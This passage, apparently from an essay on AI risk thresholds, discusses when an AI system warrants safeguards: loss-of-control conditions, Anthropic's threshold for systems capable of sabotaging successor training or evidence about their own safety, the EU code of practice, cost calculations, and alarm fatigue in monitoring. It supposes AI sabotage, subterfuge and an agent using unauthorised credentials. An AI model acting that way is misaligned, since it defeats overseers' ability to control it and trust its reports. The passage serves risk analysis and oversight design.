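| Agent in an isolated test | Yes | Yes | Supposedly not | Not outside the test | Tests of the isolation, and a person watching |
| Agent with a company's accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Spending limits, approval of irreversible steps, outside monitoring, a tested way to stop it |

The thermostat meets two conditions but is harmless because it can't plan. So the rule has to separate the necessary conditions from those that add to the danger. The ability to carry out long plans seems necessary for a deliberate power grab, but not for passive loss of control, because people can become dependent on a system that only answers questions.

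Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems combines conditions in this way. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". A list of the system's own abilities would leave out heavy reliance, among other things. In the near term, Anthropic expects the threshold to matter most for systems inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

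The threshold also depends on what such systems could do if something directed them toward sabotage, deliberately or by accident. Applying it doesn't require showing that a system has goals, let alone real ones, so defenders of both the tool view and the step view could accept it.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, takes a similar approach. It lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories developing the most powerful models must always assess. They must consider a model's abilities, its tendencies, and the circumstances of its use, such as its access to tools and the level of human oversight. They must also include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

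This approach leads to more argument because each condition is itself a matter of degree. Somebody has to decide what counts as a long plan or as extensive access, and a company can dispute each decision. The best arrangement is probably a short list of conditions with an exact, cautious line for each one. Nearly all of these conditions are easier to check than agency. For example, an auditor can find out whether an agent has a password without settling any question in the philosophy of mind.

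### What each kind of mistake costs

A cautious line will sometimes impose safeguards on harmless systems. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the costs compare. Let a false alarm, meaning safeguards on a harmless system, cost 1, and let a missed danger cost 50. If the probability that a system is dangerous is *p*, leaving it without safeguards costs 50*p* on average, and adding them costs 1 − *p*. Safeguards pay when 50*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when

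$$p>\frac{1}{51}\approx 2\%.$$

This assumes that the safeguards always work. If they prevent only half of the harm, they pay above about 4%.

This calculation can test Bongard and Levin's claim that overestimating a system's agency is "no worse than underestimating agency". They argue that both mistakes make a person's dealings with the system less effective. Someone who pleads with a thermostat wastes time, and so does someone who tries to control a dog by studying its neurons.

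Read literally, the claim is true in the example, since a false alarm does far less harm than a missed danger. But the reason Bongard and Levin give suggests that the two mistakes are about equally bad. If they were, safeguards would be justified only for a system that was more likely than not to be dangerous, and people would have to ignore a 40% chance of disaster. Bongard and Levin are writing about predicting and influencing systems, not about safety, and their reason shows only that both mistakes have a downside.

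They also mention that evolution has made people quick to see agency in things. A common explanation is that this bias helped our ancestors because missing a real agent was more dangerous than imagining one. A walker who takes a stick for a snake loses a moment, but one who fails to notice a real snake may die.

However, overestimating agency isn't always the safer mistake. A person who believes that a chatbot understands and cares about them may follow its bad advice. A manager who credits an agent with good judgement may give it access to the company's accounts and stop checking its work. It is more cautious to overestimate what a system might do against people's wishes, which doesn't require attributing much understanding or goodwill to it.

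The calculation also gives a workable way to make safeguards proportional. Safeguards differ in how much they cost if they turn out to be unnecessary, so each has its own break-even point. The cost ratios below are invented.

| Safeguard | Cost of a missed danger, as a multiple of a false alarm | Worth having when the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records of everything the system does | 1,000 | 0.1% |
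| Requiring approval for payments | 50 | 2% |
| Delaying release for months | 5 | 17% |

As a system's estimated danger rises smoothly, safeguards become worthwhile one after another. Bongard and Levin give a similar example, in which the most useful description of a computer changes after it is switched on. For the first few microseconds, it is best described as moving electrons, and after that as following a program. No discrete event separates the two stages, but a competent programmer would notice the change.

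Some safeguards also bring other benefits. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If the company's own account is right, the delay would have been partly worthwhile even if the model had posed no danger.

### Suspecting everything, suspecting nothing and ignoring alarms

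A little agency doesn't imply enough danger to justify any safeguard, so a continuum doesn't make every system suspect, contrary to what some critics say. A thermostat may have a little agency, but it is so unlikely to contribute to a loss of control that even keeping records of its behaviour to guard against one would be a waste. Someone can accept, with Chin and colleagues, that people could lose control to AI long before it became very capable, and still concentrate safeguards on cases where the conditions for serious harm occur together.

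The opposite objection is that no system on a continuum is special. Like the heap paradox, it relies on comparing each system with its neighbour, whereas a threshold compares every system with the same line. A voting age of eighteen separates people born only a day apart, but that doesn't mean toddlers should vote or adults shouldn't.

Comparing neighbouring models is dangerous, though, because it is an easy way for a company to decide what to release. Suppose a developer approves any model that scores no more than 0.10 above the previous one. If each generation adds 0.08, every model will pass, yet five generations will raise the score from 0.30 to 0.70, past the switching point at 0.60. A fixed threshold of 0.37 would have ruled out the first new model, which scored 0.38.

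The objection about alarms is more serious. With a threshold as low as 2%, most alarms will be false, and people stop responding to alarms that are nearly always false, as nurses do when hospital monitors beep all day. Suppose that 10 systems in 1,000 are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. It will raise 108 alarms, of which 9 are real. If the staff grow tired and investigate only half of the alarms, they will catch four or five dangerous systems on average. A test that flags 70% of the dangerous systems and 1% of the harmless ones will raise about 17 alarms, of which 7 are real. If the staff investigate all of those, they will catch 7 dangerous systems, more than with the more sensitive test.

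So the 2% figure is a better guide to standing safeguards than to when to summon a person. Standing safeguards work without anyone paying attention, and include limits on spending, narrow access to passwords, or a waiting period for every new model. Anthropic plans to collect records of all its critical AI development work and have AI systems check them for problems. That could spare people many false alarms, but it also means relying on AI systems to watch other AI systems. An alarm should interrupt a person only when the probability is higher and it points to something definite, such as an agent using a password nobody gave it.
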